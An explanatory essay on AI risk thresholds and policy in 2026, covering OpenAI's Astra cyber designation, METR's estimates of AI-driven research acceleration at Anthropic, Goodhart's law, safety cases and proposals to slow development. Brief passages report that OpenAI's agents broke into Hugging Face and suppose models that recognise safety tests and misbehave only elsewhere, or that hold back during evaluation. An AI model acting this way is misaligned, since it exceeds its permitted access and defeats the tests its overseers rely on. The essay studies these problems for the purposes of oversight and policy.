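On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

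OpenAI treated Astra as dangerous until it had evidence to the contrary, whereas companies usually treat a model as below a threshold until a test shows otherwise. This mattered because OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development at the Critical level. If the company had waited for its own verdict, it would have continued development for another 25 days under weaker controls. It also had evidence beyond test results, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

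The precaution looks right in hindsight, but one case is weak evidence that the rule works. Nobody can completely rule out a dangerous ability, so a company that applied the rule literally would treat every model as Critical. The company has to state in advance what evidence would be enough to treat a model as not Critical, for example that specialists spent a stated number of weeks trying to make the model carry out an attack and failed. It could then count how often it took precautions with models that turned out to be harmless.

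### Has AI doubled the speed of AI research?

Anthropic has a threshold for a less direct danger, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). If a model speeds up AI research, its successor arrives sooner and speeds up research further, and each round leaves less time to check that the new model is safe. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic reaches the threshold when AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

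Anthropic and METR have published several estimates of how close the company is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and Zvi recalls the figures from two of the company's system cards.

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| The private version of that report | Just under 2, possibly more |
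| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5, but no sustained doubling |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

In the private version of its report, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In the public version, it said only that the factor was not yet 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

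That depends partly on the definition. Anthropic's threshold covers only the speed-up due to AI, while METR's factor of two includes every cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8, which is less than a doubling. The overall factor would have to be 2.25 for AI's part to reach a doubling, and METR's range extends well beyond that. This calculation assumes that the causes simply add up, but a new employee may achieve more because of AI. The 80% is also a subjective estimate, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the figure.

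The doubling also has to last, and a company can't confirm that it has made two years of progress in one until the year is over. By then it has the more capable models that the safeguards were meant for. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so a doubling due to AI, if there has been one, is probably recent. Anthropic therefore needs indicators that give earlier warning, such as the one METR used to calculate 1.97.

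### The data behind the factor of two

METR's main figure, the speed-up of 1.9, comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figure's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

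The result also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Employees report far larger gains. In informal emoji polls, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers the polls very weak evidence. In a separate survey about AI use, METR (2026) warned that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. In its review of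 Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the company's use of a staff survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing.

Even accurate answers would not show how fast the company is moving overall. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more. But those experiments still need computers, and most of the extra ideas may not work.

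Code is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled the researchers' output. A common economic model shows how such an inference can work. It sets

output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

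where s is the importance of coding. If code grows eightfold and the other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^s, which is exactly 2 when s is one third and larger when coding matters more. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. An AI system that writes three lines where a person would have written one violates that assumption. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and twice the output from researchers need not mean models that improve twice as fast.

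METR had stronger evidence than this, but the public can't see most of it. Zvi says METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and could disclose only that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of its team agreed on the factor of about two. But Zvi also says the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the finding probably doesn't just reflect its expectations.

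The difference between 1.8 and 2.0 shouldn't matter much to Anthropic's decision. Protecting models against theft takes months of work, and a company at 1.8 has almost as much reason to start as one at 2.0. In November McCandlish promised new safety and security measures, along with a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. The measures would be useful whether or not Anthropic turns out to be over the threshold.

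### What happens to a score once something depends on it

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. This observation, known as Goodhart's law, has since become a common objection to targets of all kinds.

Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to spend. Each unit spent on general training adds 1 to the model's ability and 1 to its benchmark score. Each unit spent on practising the benchmark's format adds 3 to the score and nothing to ability. While nobody cares about the score, the developer spends everything on general training, so score and ability rise together. Researchers find a perfect correlation and recommend the benchmark. Investors then choose companies by their scores, so the developer spends everything on the format and gains 30 points without any new ability. The correlation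 fails even though the benchmark has not changed, because the developer now has a reason to raise the score without raising ability.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one AI model as the true judge of answers and trained a second, the proxy, to imitate its judgements. They then had a language model write many answers and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. The true score followed

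R = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score rises to 2.5 when d is 5 and is back at zero when d is 10. The proxy's score keeps rising the whole time. A little selection improves the answers, because the proxy is mostly right. With more selection, the best-scoring answers are increasingly the ones that the proxy overrates.

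Safety tests have a more awkward form of the same problem. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model. In tests, 20 of them misbehave. Another five recognise the tests and misbehave only elsewhere, and the other 75 never misbehave. The developer discards the 20, so the share of versions that misbehave in tests falls from 20% to zero. The share that misbehave anywhere also falls, from 25% to about 6%. The tests have done some good, but they can't detect any of the misbehaviour that remains.

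A developer usually wants a high score on a benchmark and a low one on a test for dangerous abilities. It can get the low score by putting less effort into elicitation, which is one way the detection rate in the first calculation could fall from 90% to 50%. A faster measured pace of progress may attract investors to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published, but it also brings the company closer to a threshold under its own policy. Testers can reduce these pressures by writing new items after training has finished and by letting someone other than the developer decide how much effort to put into elicitation. These steps protect a test only while developers can't learn what is in it.

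### Who has to prove what

If tests miss dangers, one answer is to make the developer show that a model is safe instead of making a regulator show that it isn't. Nuclear power and aviation do this with safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments an AI developer could make. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. Once that is no longer true, the developer can argue that its controls would stop the model from causing one, or that the model would behave well even without them.

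A safety case makes each assumption explicit. To argue that a model can't carry out a cyberattack, a developer might claim that the test tasks resemble real attacks, that elicitation was thorough, that the model didn't hold back, that nobody will give it better tools after release, and that the graders made no serious mistakes. If each claim is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the probability that all five are true is only about 77%.

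Critics can reply that nobody knows how to prove some of these claims. If regulators insist on proof, they in effect ban the model, and if they accept less, the safety case is paperwork from a company that wants its model to be judged safe. Large companies can also afford the paperwork more easily than small ones.

People who want developers to carry the burden of proof don't ask for certainty, and a developer's case can help even when it fails. Anthropic's February risk report made this general kind of case about automated research, and METR found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. One flaw was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do research entirely by itself. That possibility became the main issue within months. But METR could only publish its criticism, and developers don't really carry the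 burden of proof unless someone can withhold permission.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures adopted early on weak evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but harm may occur while governments wait for better evidence.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. Protection costs 10, and without it a real danger would do damage of 100. If the government waits six months, it will know for certain whether the danger is real, but a real danger will do damage of 30 in the meantime.

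- Acting now costs 10.
- Never acting costs 20% of 100, which is 20.
- Waiting, then acting if necessary, costs 20% of (30 + 10), which is 8.

Waiting is slightly better. But if progress is faster and the damage in those six months would be 50, the loss from waiting is 12 and acting now is better. The evidence about the danger is the same in both cases, but faster progress increases the loss from waiting.

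The dilemma arguably supports any policy, since a government that wants to wait and one that wants to act can both cite it, and no one has reliable values for the 20% or the 30. It is more useful for comparing kinds of policies. Compulsory incident reports and access for outside evaluators are fairly cheap, easy to reverse, and produce the missing evidence, so they make sense across a wide range of estimates. A ban on training large models would need a much stronger case.

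### Slowing down

If evidence arrives too slowly, another option is to slow model development. An open letter in July 2026 called for pacing AI development, and on 12 September Amodei urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination and global cooperation. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

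Companies that want to keep to an agreed pace need something to measure. They could count training compute, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a company might keep to a compute limit and still speed up. They could limit the growth of a capability index, but METR's interval for Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, so an inspector couldn't tell whether a company had sped up by half or nearly tripled its pace. Limiting the index would also give companies a reason to score badly on it.

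Inspectors would also have to examine models before release. According to The Indian Express, METR's data covered three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, because a model can speed up research from then on even if it is never released. Bot Mutiny says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and covered one company that had invited them.

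Many opponents worry that if the careful companies slow down and the others don't, the most advanced models will come from the others. Anthropic was speeding up during the same months that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Supporters can answer that this is why Amodei wants companies to slow down together rather than alone. Some agreements would also be easier to check than an overall pace. For example, companies could agree to wait 60 days between the end of a model's training and its first use in their own research. An inspector could check this with the training records and wouldn't need an index of capability. A fixed wait would allow time for testing, but it wouldn't control the pace, because it wouldn't limit how much each new model improves on the last.

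### Policy without AGI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should not organise their plans around AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of ability leads to sudden effects on the world. A nuclear explosion was an obvious event with immediate consequences, but if a company announced AGI tomorrow, businesses would still need years to reorganise their work around it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to change their layout and way of working. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer policymakers to make society more resilient to specific harms, for instance by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in software.

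In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a research goal. They say the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things and lets researchers put off deciding what "general" should mean. They recommend more specific goals, with more people involved in choosing them. The same reasoning applies to a law or contract that mentions AGI without saying who benefits from reaching it or what should change when someone does.

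Basing decisions on observed effects avoids most of the measurement problem. A regulator can count successful cyberattacks or cases of fraud without deciding whether the system responsible was intelligent. But this means waiting until harm has occurred, and the first observed harm could be a catastrophic pandemic. AI could also speed up AI research inside one company long before other businesses have reorganised around it, and if METR is right about Anthropic, that speed-up has already begun. The slow spread of electricity is therefore little reassurance that AI's effects will be gradual.

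Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that faster progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to the rest of research. METR's November tests of judgement partly support this, since its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work is needed. Regulators can give up AGI as a target and still act before harm occurs, because thresholds for help with biological weapons or for the speed of AI research concern specific dangers that they can test for in advance. They still have to cope with missed detections, delays and developers who want a particular result, but they can at least say what they are trying to prevent.
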